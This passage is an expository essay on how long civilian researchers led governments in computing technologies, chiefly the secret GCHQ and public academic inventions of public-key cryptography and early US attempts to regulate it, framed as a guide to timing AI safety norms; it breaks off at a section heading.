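# How long civilians stayed ahead of the state in computing, and what that implies for AI safety norms

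## What counts as a civilian lead and how to measure it

University researchers, hobbyists and volunteer programmers shaped several of the technologies that modern computing depends on. In the usual account, governments came later, as buyers, users or regulators. Four cases are well documented. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line, because the key that locks a message can be public while the key that unlocks it stays private. Packet networks, the largest of which is the internet, split data into small addressed pieces that travel separately over shared lines, and the receiving machine puts them back together. A personal computer is small and cheap enough for one person to own and control. Open-source software has human-readable code that anyone may read, change and pass on.

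Researchers and companies are proposing safety norms for artificial intelligence (AI), such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. How far civilians were ahead of the state in each earlier case, and for how long, is relevant to when those norms should be set. If civilians had years to set the terms for a technology, and those terms lasted, that is some reason to settle AI norms early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the internet: early design choices and security protocols shape later governance problems, and the chance to set up effective rules for AI "may not remain open indefinitely".

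In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with acting early, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. As Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Collingridge proposed several remedies, such as keeping a range of technical options open so that society does not come to depend on any one of them. They add that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

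The evidence since then suggests a real tension with many exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators did well where they already understood how a harm came about, even if the technology was new. For example, they brought car exhaust under control after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. They did worse with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose computing better than it fits car exhaust.

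### Outsiders, civilians and the state

Here, the state means a national government and the bodies under its command, including regulators, armed forces, intelligence agencies and government laboratories. A civilian is any person or organisation outside the state. An outsider is a civilian person or group that shapes a technology without the authority of a government or a dominant company. A student computer club and a national telephone monopoly are both civilian, but only the club is an outsider, because it has to persuade people to adopt its designs, while the monopoly can impose them on its customers much as a ministry can by decree. An outsider can lose that status, for example when a hobbyist's firm grows into a dominant company. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are civilian, but the largest are hardly outsiders.

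Whether work counts as civilian does not depend on who paid for it. Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, wrote his thesis, *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems* (1979), at Stanford, a private university. Its title page credits grants from the National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and the US Army. The US Defense Department funded the early research behind the internet but left most design decisions to the researchers, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation. Entrepreneurs of the personal computer era also benefited from public money. Many founders of computer and internet companies first used a computer as graduate students in federally funded research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

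A definition that excluded anyone with a government grant would therefore leave very little to measure. It would also confuse who does the research with who pays for it, which statisticians treat as separate questions. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the international handbook on research statistics, recommends surveying the organisations that perform research and then working out what portion of their spending came from government. By the same distinction, historical work belongs to the state if an agency writes the specification and a contractor builds to it, and is civilian if the researchers choose what to build and whether to publish it, even when an agency pays. Many contracts fall in between, and for those it is better to describe the arrangement than to rely heavily on the label. Civilians can lead with state funding, but the funding undermines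 any claim that they led without help, so it is a misreading to cite these cases as proof that government should stay away from new technology.

Adoption means putting a technology to regular use, so a laboratory trial does not count. Absorption is the broader process by which large institutions come to buy, run, fund or regulate a technology that outsiders had shaped. A government can absorb a technology it hardly uses, for instance by licensing everyone else's use of it.

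A norm is a shared expectation about how a technology should be built or used, whether or not anyone has written it into law. Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes so difficult or expensive to change that it persists even if people know of a better one. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a classic description of this in 1980. He argued that people have the widest choice when a technology first appears, and that once they have committed equipment, money and habit to it, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies his description to early US Senate hearings on AI. Economists have since built formal models of lock-in. It can preserve a bad norm as firmly as a good one, and a norm may outlast everyone who believed in it because it is too hard to remove.

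### Four kinds of lead

A civilian lead is the length of time civilians were ahead of the state, but "ahead" can mean different things. Civilians can be first to invent something but late to use it, or they can still be using it decades after the government began regulating it. There is no standard set of measures, so the four in the table were devised to compare these technologies, and someone else could reasonably define them differently.

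| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Invention lead | civilians make the invention | the state makes the same invention on its own |
| Use lead | civilians first use the technology | the state first uses it operationally |
| Scale lead | civilians first use the technology | the state's agencies use it routinely |
| Rule lead | civilians first use the technology | a binding government rule first applies to it |

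Each lead is the stopping year minus the starting year. It is positive if civilians were first and negative if the state was. Rule lead is set to zero if a rule already covered the technology when civilians began to use it.

An agency that reads about a civilian invention and copies it has not invented it independently, so invention lead is undefined where the state never made the invention on its own. Operational use means that some real task depended on the technology. Routine use across agencies means that most large agencies rely on it for everyday work. Governments seldom record the year when that happened, so scale lead is the least precise of the four figures and is often better given as a range.

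Binding rules include statutes, regulations, licence conditions and court decisions, but not guidance that agencies or companies may ignore. Old laws make the lead harder to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that a technology without dedicated rules can still be subject to oversight, because courts apply existing law. Its example is the prosecution of Robert Morris, the student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. Under the convention, a rule that already names the whole class of product, as an export-control list might, gives a rule lead of zero. A general law, such as one against fraud, counts from the date a court or regulator first applies it to the technology.

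An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose a navy laboratory works out in 1968 how to relay text messages from one small radio to the next without a central mast, and files the result away as secret. In 1972 two amateur sailors independently discover the same method, and by 1974 their sailing club is using it to pass on weather warnings. The coastguard starts using it in 1979. In 1986 the government requires every operator to hold a licence. By 1995 most large agencies routinely use such radios.

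- Invention lead: 1968 − 1972 = −4 years.
- Use lead: 1979 − 1974 = 5 years.
- Scale lead: 1995 − 1974 = 21 years.
- Rule lead: 1986 − 1974 = 12 years.

Depending on the measure, a writer could truthfully report that the state was four years ahead or that civilians were 21 years ahead. The scale lead minus the use lead is 16 years, the time the government took to go from its first working radio to general use. None of that delay came from ignorance of the technology. The licensing rule arrived nine years before routine use, so for most of the period the state was regulating something its own agencies had hardly adopted.

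The four numbers don't measure what happened to the sailors' way of doing things. Suppose the club had a norm that every radio relays every message, whoever sent it. The 1986 licence might have made that compulsory, or it might have let operators charge for relaying and so ended the practice. Norm survival, meaning whether a norm set by outsiders still governed practice after absorption, needs a separate judgement for each case. A long lead gives outsiders time to spread their norms, but large institutions may discard them anyway, and a norm only two or three years old may last if the first big buyer happens to like it. We can use the historical record to test whether long leads help norms survive, but only if the definition of success excludes the length of the lead. We should also choose the norm from what outsiders wrote or did before absorption, because working backwards from present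 practice would turn up only the norms that survived.

### How economists estimate adoption lags

A civilian lead looks similar to what economists call an adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that this lag averaged 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

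Records of first use are missing for most countries, so Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), inferred the date from the shape of the usage curve. They describe each country's curve as roughly a copy of a common one, shifted sideways if the technology arrived late and up or down according to how intensively the country uses it. The curve is steep at first, because each new version of a technology adds a lot when there are few others, and it flattens later. A country whose curve is already flat must therefore have started long ago, while one whose curve is still steep but flattening quickly must have started recently.

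The earlier working paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), also titled *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, gives the equation:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, y is the logarithm of national income, y − l is the logarithm of income per head, and T is the unknown year of adoption. β₁ accounts for differences in how intensively countries use the technology, β₂ is a steady trend, and ε is the error. Comin and Hobijn took the values μ = 1.3 and α = 0.3 from other research. After adjusting for income, ln(t − T) is the only term that curves over time. Its slope is 1/(t − T), which falls from 0.2 five years after adoption to 0.02 after fifty years, and this change lets the method estimate T. Comin and Hobijn first fitted the equation to American data, kept the resulting β₂ and β₃ for every other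 country, and then estimated β₁ and T separately for each country. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

For steam and motor ships, dated from an American patent of 1788, the method gives adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These years are estimates that best fit the later tonnage figures, not dates from archives. The method fails fairly often. Of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, 836 gave a plausible and precise estimate. Most of the rejected estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

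The usable estimates in the 2008 version have a mean lag of 47 years, slightly above the published figure. The median is 35 years and the standard deviation is 39, so few individual lags are close to the mean. Lags have also shortened by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and half of the countries had personal computers and the internet within 15 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years overall, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks.

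The 14-year adoption lag for personal computers describes whole countries, so it can't show how long governments took to catch up with civilians. The figures behind the estimate count every personal computer in a country, and the internet figures count everyone with access, with no separate line for government. If every ministry in a country had kept using typewriters for another decade while households and firms bought computers, the national lag would barely change. An adoption lag also runs from an invention anywhere in the world to its arrival in one country, while a civilian lead compares civilians with the state. Estimating a civilian lead requires documents such as purchase records, surveys of agencies and the texts of rules.

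A related method comes closer to measuring scale lead. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) calculates how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as intensively as another country does. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 had as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. The method ignores who had the first machine. Calculating how many years earlier civilians had reached government offices' level of use would give a better measure of scale lead than any single date for "routine use", but governments have not published the yearly counts this requires.

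### Secret work, unfinished leads and chosen cases

Intelligence agencies do not announce their inventions, and some come to light only decades later. One was the public-key method that a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote up in 1973, about four years before academics published theirs, according to the encyclopedia article *RSA (algorithm)*. In the hypothetical radio case, anyone writing before the navy opened its files would have found no state invention. If the files also showed that submarines had used the radios since 1970, the use lead would drop from 5 years to −4. Disclosures of state work can shorten or reverse a civilian lead but never lengthen it, so it is safer to treat published invention and use leads as upper limits wherever an intelligence agency had reason to care about the technology. Secrecy affects scale and rule leads less, because a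 government can hardly hide a technology that most of its agencies use every day, and the rules that bind the public are nearly always public.

Some leads have not ended yet. If civilians began to use a technology eight years ago and agencies still do not use it routinely, the scale lead is "at least eight years". Recording it as eight years understates it, and omitting it is worse, because the comparison then includes only technologies that governments adopted quickly. Measured adoption lags for recent technologies are also limited by when the data end. Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009 and have data up to 2023, so no country in their sample could show a lag of more than 14 years, whereas a lag of two centuries was possible for cotton spindles, which they date from 1779. The apparent speed-up in adoption is probably partly real, but some of it must come from the shorter window. Any figure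 for an AI lead that has not ended will also need to be given as "at least" that many years.

Public-key cryptography, packet networks, personal computers and open-source software are famous partly because outsiders did well with them, so choosing them as cases will tend to make early outsiders look influential. Vermeer faced a similar problem and was open about it, explaining that he chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and also because they differ from one another. Including nuclear technology helps correct the bias, because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information, leaving civilians no lead to measure. The four computing cases also omit technologies that hobbyists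 built and abandoned before any agency noticed, and nobody has a list of those. The four cases can therefore show how a civilian lead arises and ends, but not how often outsiders get one.

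## Public-key cryptography: the secret and the public inventions

In one of the four cases, a government agency made the invention first and kept it secret for more than twenty years. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1976. Academics in California and Massachusetts independently worked them out between 1974 and 1977. Both groups started from the problem of getting keys to the people who needed them.

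In conventional encryption, the sender and the recipient share one secret key, a string of digits that controls how the cipher scrambles a message. They can't send the key over the line they are trying to protect, so somebody has to carry it. A network of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys if every pair has its own, which is 4,950 keys for 100 people and 499,500 for 1,000. Diffie's *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) put the number for the North American telephone system at twenty million billion.

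Van Oorschot explains in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that armed forces could cope for a time because they have couriers and a fixed chain of command. The US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, reportedly owned the largest printing press in the world, partly to print keys. A cheaper arrangement is a key distribution centre, a trusted office that shares one key with each user and issues a new key for each conversation. But anyone who gets into the centre can read everybody's messages. Whitfield Diffie, then a researcher at Stanford, saw little point in an unbreakable cipher if someone could steal or subpoena the keys.

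### How the two methods work

Diffie-Hellman exchange lets two people arrive at the same secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Cryptographers call the two people Alice and Bob. The notation "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q.

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on a large prime number q and a smaller number g.
2. Alice picks a secret number a and sends Bob gᵃ mod q.
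3. Bob picks a secret number b and sends Alice gᵇ mod q.
4. Alice raises the number she received to the power a, and Bob raises his to the power b. Both now have gᵃᵇ mod q, since the order of the exponents makes no difference.

They can use the result as the key for an ordinary cipher. The eavesdropper has q, g and the two transmitted numbers, but neither exponent. Recovering an exponent from these is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it is very hard when q is large. For a prime of 1,000 bits (about 300 digits), Alice needs roughly 2,000 multiplications, while Diffie estimated that the best attack known in 1988 took about 10³⁰ operations. Nobody had proved that an eavesdropper must solve the discrete logarithm problem to find the key, so there might be an easier way.

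RSA, named after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a full public-key cipher. Diffie gives an example small enough to check by hand.

1. Alice picks two primes, 17 and 31, and multiplies them to get N = 527.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 16 × 30 = 480.
3. She picks e = 7, which has no factor in common with 480, and finds d = 343, because 7 × 343 = 2,401 = 5 × 480 + 1.
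4. She publishes N and e as her public key and keeps d and the two primes to herself.
5. Bob wants to send her the message 2. He calculates 2⁷ mod 527 = 128 and sends 128.
6. Alice calculates 128³⁴³ mod 527 and gets 2.

The last step works because 128³⁴³ = 2²⁴⁰¹ = (2⁴⁸⁰)⁵ × 2. By Euler's theorem, dividing 2⁴⁸⁰ by 527 leaves a remainder of 1, so only the final 2 is left. Anyone who can split 527 into 17 × 31 can find d as easily as Alice did. With primes of a hundred digits or more, nobody at the time could split the product. The inventors first recommended primes of 40 digits, then raised this to 50 and then to 100 as they revised their report.

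Alice can also run the calculation in reverse to sign a message. Her signature on the message 2 is 2³⁴³ mod 527 = 349. Anyone can use her public key to confirm that 349⁷ mod 527 = 2, but only someone who knows d could have produced 349.

RSA ran at about a thousandth of the speed of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the conventional cipher that the US government approved in 1976. Designers therefore came to use public-key methods for signatures and for delivering a short key, and encrypted the message itself with a conventional cipher.

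### Non-secret encryption at GCHQ

James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, had assumed like everyone else that a recipient must know some secret in advance, because otherwise an interceptor could read the message just as well. A Bell Telephone report from 1944 changed his mind. Its unknown author suggested that the recipient of a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker for anyone listening in, then subtract the noise at his own end. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the difference was that the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night, he wondered whether ordinary digital messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that it was possible in theory.

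Ellis (1970) set out that proof in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, using three enormous look-up tables. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender uses x and the second table to scramble the message. The recipient then uses k and the third table to unscramble it. An interceptor who has all three tables but not k must search through about 2¹⁰⁰ entries. No one could build such tables, and Ellis was clear that he had proved only that the idea was logically possible. He hoped that someone better at mathematics would find a function to replace the tables.

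That took almost four years. According to Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, GCHQ's chief mathematician had no objection in principle but could not think of a way to do it, and several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after starting a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later, his mentor described the problem to him as a mathematical puzzle, and he had the outline of a solution that evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said it had helped not to know how many people had already failed.

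*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November 1973, is barely more than a page long. In its method, the recipient multiplies two primes P and Q and sends the product N to the sender. The sender raises each block of the message to the power N and sends the remainder mod N, and the recipient recovers the block using P and Q. This is RSA with the public exponent e set equal to N. Ellis regarded the two as variants of one method. RSA is more convenient because the user can choose a small e, so encryption takes little computation. Cocks's decryption is more efficient because it works with P and Q separately, a technique RSA programmers later adopted.

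Cocks's colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson soon found another approach. Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dated 21 January, described a method that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, the sender removes the first padlock and returns the box, and the recipient opens it. The padlocks represent secret exponents, which the two parties can apply and remove in any order. The method requires sending three bits for every bit of message, compared with two for Cocks's method.

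This is closely related to Diffie-Hellman exchange but not identical to it. Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, dated 10 August 1976, contains the exchange itself. He called the report a "much-delayed response" to some estimates of equipment costs. By then he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he had no proof that his method was secure. He admitted that the same was true of ordinary ciphers but said that it still worried him.

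GCHQ published the story in December 1997, and some historians were uneasy about the evidence. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told the journalist Duncan Campbell that it was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" to have only retyped web versions of the reports, which someone could have altered. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999) added that GCHQ had refused to supply copies of the originals. Better evidence has appeared since. GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016). A scan of the original of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* has SECRET stamped on its pages. Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, also referred to a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson in an internal memo of 15 October 1976, which Bomgardner describes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the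 NSA's history centre. Arenth was writing for colleagues two decades before GCHQ claimed any credit, so the main dates are probably right.

### The public inventors

Ralph Merkle started on the problem in the autumn of 1974, as an undergraduate at Berkeley. He proposed it as a project for a course on computer security, but the lecturer could not understand the proposal even after several rewrites, and Merkle dropped the course.

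Merkle's idea was to hide a key among a million puzzles. Alice sends Bob a million short encrypted messages, each containing a different key and each weak enough to break in about half a million guesses. Bob breaks one of them and uses the key inside to encrypt a test message, which he sends back. Alice tries her keys on it until one decrypts it. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle Bob chose, so she should expect to break half of them before she finds it. At 10,000 guesses a second, Bob needs less than a minute and the eavesdropper needs 25 million seconds, or more than nine months. That margin is modest by the standards of cryptography, but the scheme showed that two strangers could agree on a secret in public. Merkle submitted a paper to the *Communications of the ACM* in August 1975. The journal rejected it repeatedly before publishing it in April 1978.

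In 1970 Diffie was working at Stanford for John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who was interested in buying and selling through home terminals. Diffie wondered what could replace a signature on a contract if there was no paper. He was also suspicious of the government's plan for an encryption standard, the future DES, because he doubted that officials would approve a cipher they could not break. He began to think about how a designer might build in a trapdoor, a piece of secret knowledge that makes a hard calculation easy to reverse. He says that thinking about trapdoors led him to public-key cryptography in May 1975. A government programme therefore played some part in the civilian invention, although no official asked for it.

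In December 1975, Diffie and Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, circulated a paper describing the idea, with no working example. Merkle saw a draft two months later and contacted them. In May 1976 Hellman found the key exchange now named after him and Diffie. He and Diffie presented it at conferences in June, and on 3 June a journal received their paper *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie 1976), which the National Science Foundation partly funded. The paper credited Merkle with a partial solution, and Hellman has since suggested adding Merkle's name to the exchange.

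*New Directions* gave no example of a cipher with separate public and private keys. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman spent several months looking for one, with Rivest proposing schemes and Adleman attacking them. They succeeded in the spring of 1977, and their technical report is dated 4 April. Martin Gardner described their cipher in *Scientific American* that August. Cocks read the magazine over lunch and learned that outsiders had found his method.

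### The invention lead, idea by idea

"Public-key cryptography" covers several ideas that people had at different times, so it has several invention leads. A negative lead means the state was first.

| Idea | GCHQ's document | Civilian document | Lead by document | Lead by when the inventors had the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, December 1975 | −5.9 years | about −6 years |
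| A working cipher based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | −3.4 years | about −3.4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | +0.2 years | about −1.6 years |
| Digital signatures | none | Diffie and Hellman, December 1975 | undefined | undefined |

Treating Merkle's course proposal as the civilian starting point would shorten the first lead to a little under five years and leave GCHQ ahead.

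The order of invention is least certain for key exchange. The Americans were ahead by about two months, judging by the dates of the documents. But Ellis wrote that Williamson had recorded the method "much later than he thought of it", and Cocks dates the idea to the autumn of 1974, when Merkle was failing to interest his lecturer. Both men worked at the same agency as Williamson and gave their accounts years afterwards, but the accounts are plausible because the report of January 1974 was already close to the exchange method. Williamson is also unlikely to have got the idea from the June conferences. Bomgardner reports that Ellis wrote a classified paper in July 1976 saying that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. The journal had already had their solution for a month, so GCHQ had apparently not yet heard of it. A civilian lead of about −1.6 years, meaning that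 GCHQ was first, is therefore the better estimate, though it is less certain than the estimates for the other inventions.

GCHQ has released nothing that proposes digital signatures. According to Cocks's slides, the agency had worried about authentication, or how a recipient could know who had really sent a key, and Ellis found the answer in the draft that Diffie and Hellman circulated. The outsiders' own contribution was large, because phones and computers now rely on signatures to check who published an update before installing it.

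The NSA's role is less clear. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, announced that the agency had known of the idea first. According to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, he said the NSA had discovered it "a decade earlier", while Campbell reports him as saying "in the early seventies". Nobody has produced evidence for either version. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, thought it unclear whether the NSA had developed the method itself or had learned of it from the British or the newspapers.

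Later evidence favours the British explanation. Cocks says that GCHQ shared his method with its intelligence allies, and Arenth's memo shows that the NSA knew of Williamson's work by October 1976. In a 1979 article for the NSA's internal journal, the agency's mathematician Robert Kibler worried about outsiders discovering ideas "which formerly were known (as we suppose) only to us", but he did not say who had originated them. The NSA's 2021 Hall of Honor page, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits the discovery to GCHQ. Inman probably mistook British work for American, as Campbell suspected. If the NSA did not invent public-key cryptography independently, the dates in the table stand.

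### Why GCHQ did not use it

Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ thought "very seriously" about implementing the new method but decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but the method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. The agency preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons, and it also debated whether to take out a patent.

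Schneier argued that the British had found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and seldom need to talk securely to strangers, so in his view the people protecting military messages never saw the problem that public keys solve. Van Oorschot, repeating an observation by Diffie, also finds no sign in Ellis's 1970 report that Ellis had key management in mind.

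The report contradicts this. Ellis wrote in it that "one very profitable use for such a system would be remote key setting", which is key management under another name. He also recalled that the quantity of key material was a problem for the armed forces in the 1960s. Schneier is right about signatures, and Cocks admits that he did not foresee how much ordinary people would need encryption, but GCHQ did understand the use that mattered most to its military customers.

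The figures Williamson wrote down in 1976 support the explanation from cost. He estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. He thought that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph line and that the method was feasible "with current technology", so the objection to its expense was about value for money rather than technical feasibility. The outsiders had the same trouble with hardware. Rivest's team built a circuit board for RSA that was too expensive to sell, then designed a chip that never worked properly.

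Secrecy probably made GCHQ more cautious as well. Williamson wrote that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory, and Campbell points out that an academic in his position could have asked anyone in the world. Merkle's later work shows how that openness helped. He designed another public-key cipher, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, and offered $100 to anyone who could break it. Shamir did so in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version, and Ernie Brickell won it in 1984. Over the same years mathematicians attacked RSA by improving their methods of factoring, and it survived with longer keys. By the mid-1980s users of RSA therefore had a reason for confidence that Williamson, working through his doubts alone in 1976, could not have had.

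### The first telephones and the first products

The NSA returned to public keys because it could not distribute enough secret ones. Its secure telephone of the late 1970s, the STU-II, got a new key from a central office for each call. There were fewer than 10,000 of these phones, at $12,000 or more each, and callers were already complaining of busy signals from the key centre. The agency wanted a million phones. In 1983 it began studying a replacement, the STU-III, which would carry a certificate, a signed statement of its public key, and so would rarely need to contact a centre. The user made an ordinary call, inserted a key-shaped device, pressed a button and waited about fifteen seconds for the two phones to agree on a key.

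Schneier calls the STU-III secure telephone the first military device to use public-key cryptography and dates it to the mid-1980s, which is slightly early for a working phone. Congress's auditors at GAO found it still in development in October 1985, with production contracts planned for March 1986 (*Concerns Regarding the National Security Agency Secure Telephone Program*, 1985). Diffie, writing within months of the first deliveries, says they began in November 1987. By July 1988 the government had ordered about 80,000 phones for about $272 million, or $3,400 each, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD-Wide Audit Report on the Secure Terminal Unit-III Program* (1990).

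Civilian use began earlier, but how much earlier depends on what counts.

| First civilian use | Year | Use lead, with the STU-III in 1987 as the state's first use |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T's link encryptors | about 1980 | about +7 years |
| Commercial products, by Cocks's date | about 1985 | about +2 years |
| Lotus Notes, office software with RSA built in | 1989 | −2 years |
| PGP, an email encryption program for individuals | 1991 | −4 years |

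AT&T's devices used Diffie-Hellman exchange to protect the signals that controlled its telephone trunks, and Diffie reports that the company used the devices widely in its own network. At about the same time, Racal-Milgo began selling an encryption unit, the Datacryptor II, that could deliver keys by RSA. Cocks's slides date the Racal product and other commercial equipment to about 1985, but Diffie's date is more reliable because he was writing much closer to the time and describes how the machines worked. Regular use by a private company meets the definition of civilian use, so the use lead is positive, at about seven years.

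Large companies account for most of those seven years. AT&T was the dominant American telephone company and built its devices partly in response to a Carter administration initiative on telephone security, so it was civilian but not an outsider. Individuals had to wait for software of their own until 1991, when Philip Zimmermann released PGP, and legal trouble over export controls followed. If the measure counted only outsiders' tools for ordinary people, the state would have been about four years ahead, even though academics had published the mathematics more than a decade before the first STU-III.

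The seven-year figure is an upper limit, because parts of the US government were interested well before 1987. Sandia National Laboratories, which handled command and control of nuclear weapons, announced an RSA circuit board in 1979, though the announcement doesn't show that the board was in operational use. It was meant for seismic stations monitoring a nuclear test ban, where a signature would let the host country read the data without being able to tamper with it. Campbell reports that American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan was running RSA by 1986, which would cut the lead to about six years. He also reports that weapons engineers used the published methods in the electronic locks on nuclear warheads, but he doesn't say when they first did so. If it was before 1980, the government used the methods before civilians did.

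## Government attempts to regulate civilian encryption

American law had covered the export of cryptography for decades by the time AT&T began using its link encryptors in about 1980. Armed forces and diplomats bought nearly all encryption equipment after the Second World War, so the US government classed all such equipment as munitions, whatever its purpose. The munitions list, part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered any device or software that could keep information secret, as well as "technical data", meaning information about such products. To sell a listed product abroad, a company needed a State Department licence for that product and that customer.

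Cryptography's rule lead is therefore zero, although the law covered only exports. No American law limited the encryption people could use at home, and officials never seriously tried to get Congress to pass one, according to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. They relied on export licences, research funding, technical standards and persuasion. Diffie had been involved in the dispute since the 1970s, so his account of the government's motives calls for some caution, but official documents support the sequence of events.

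### The 1977 warning and voluntary review

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He said that IEEE groups had been "exporting technical articles on encryption", a field the ITAR covered, and that the institute and the authors might face prosecution. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

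Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. As Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts, Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. Schwartz concluded that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prohibited publishing unclassified work on ciphers. The arms export law might prohibit it if a public talk counted as an export, but a prosecution might not survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Schwartz also thought a tenured professor could withstand a long court case better than a student, so Hellman gave the talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

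The government briefly used another law more forcefully. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the office lifted both orders within the year.

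Inman then asked an internal panel for options, and it gave him three: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law similar to the one on atomic secrets, but an NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group recommended a voluntary system. It rejected compulsory review partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

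An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any changes it wanted and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might prepare the way for a compulsory one.

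By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through. Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be hard to copy in other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA was expert in the subject. Sources disagree about how long the arrangement lasted. Corrigan-Gibbs says researchers used it for a decade, and quotes Inman's explanation that it "fell apart" as uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect. Probably nobody formally ended it and most authors stopped sending papers. The council found that the NSA had asked for few changes and that the arrangement had no lasting effect on research.

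### Research grants and the 56-bit standard

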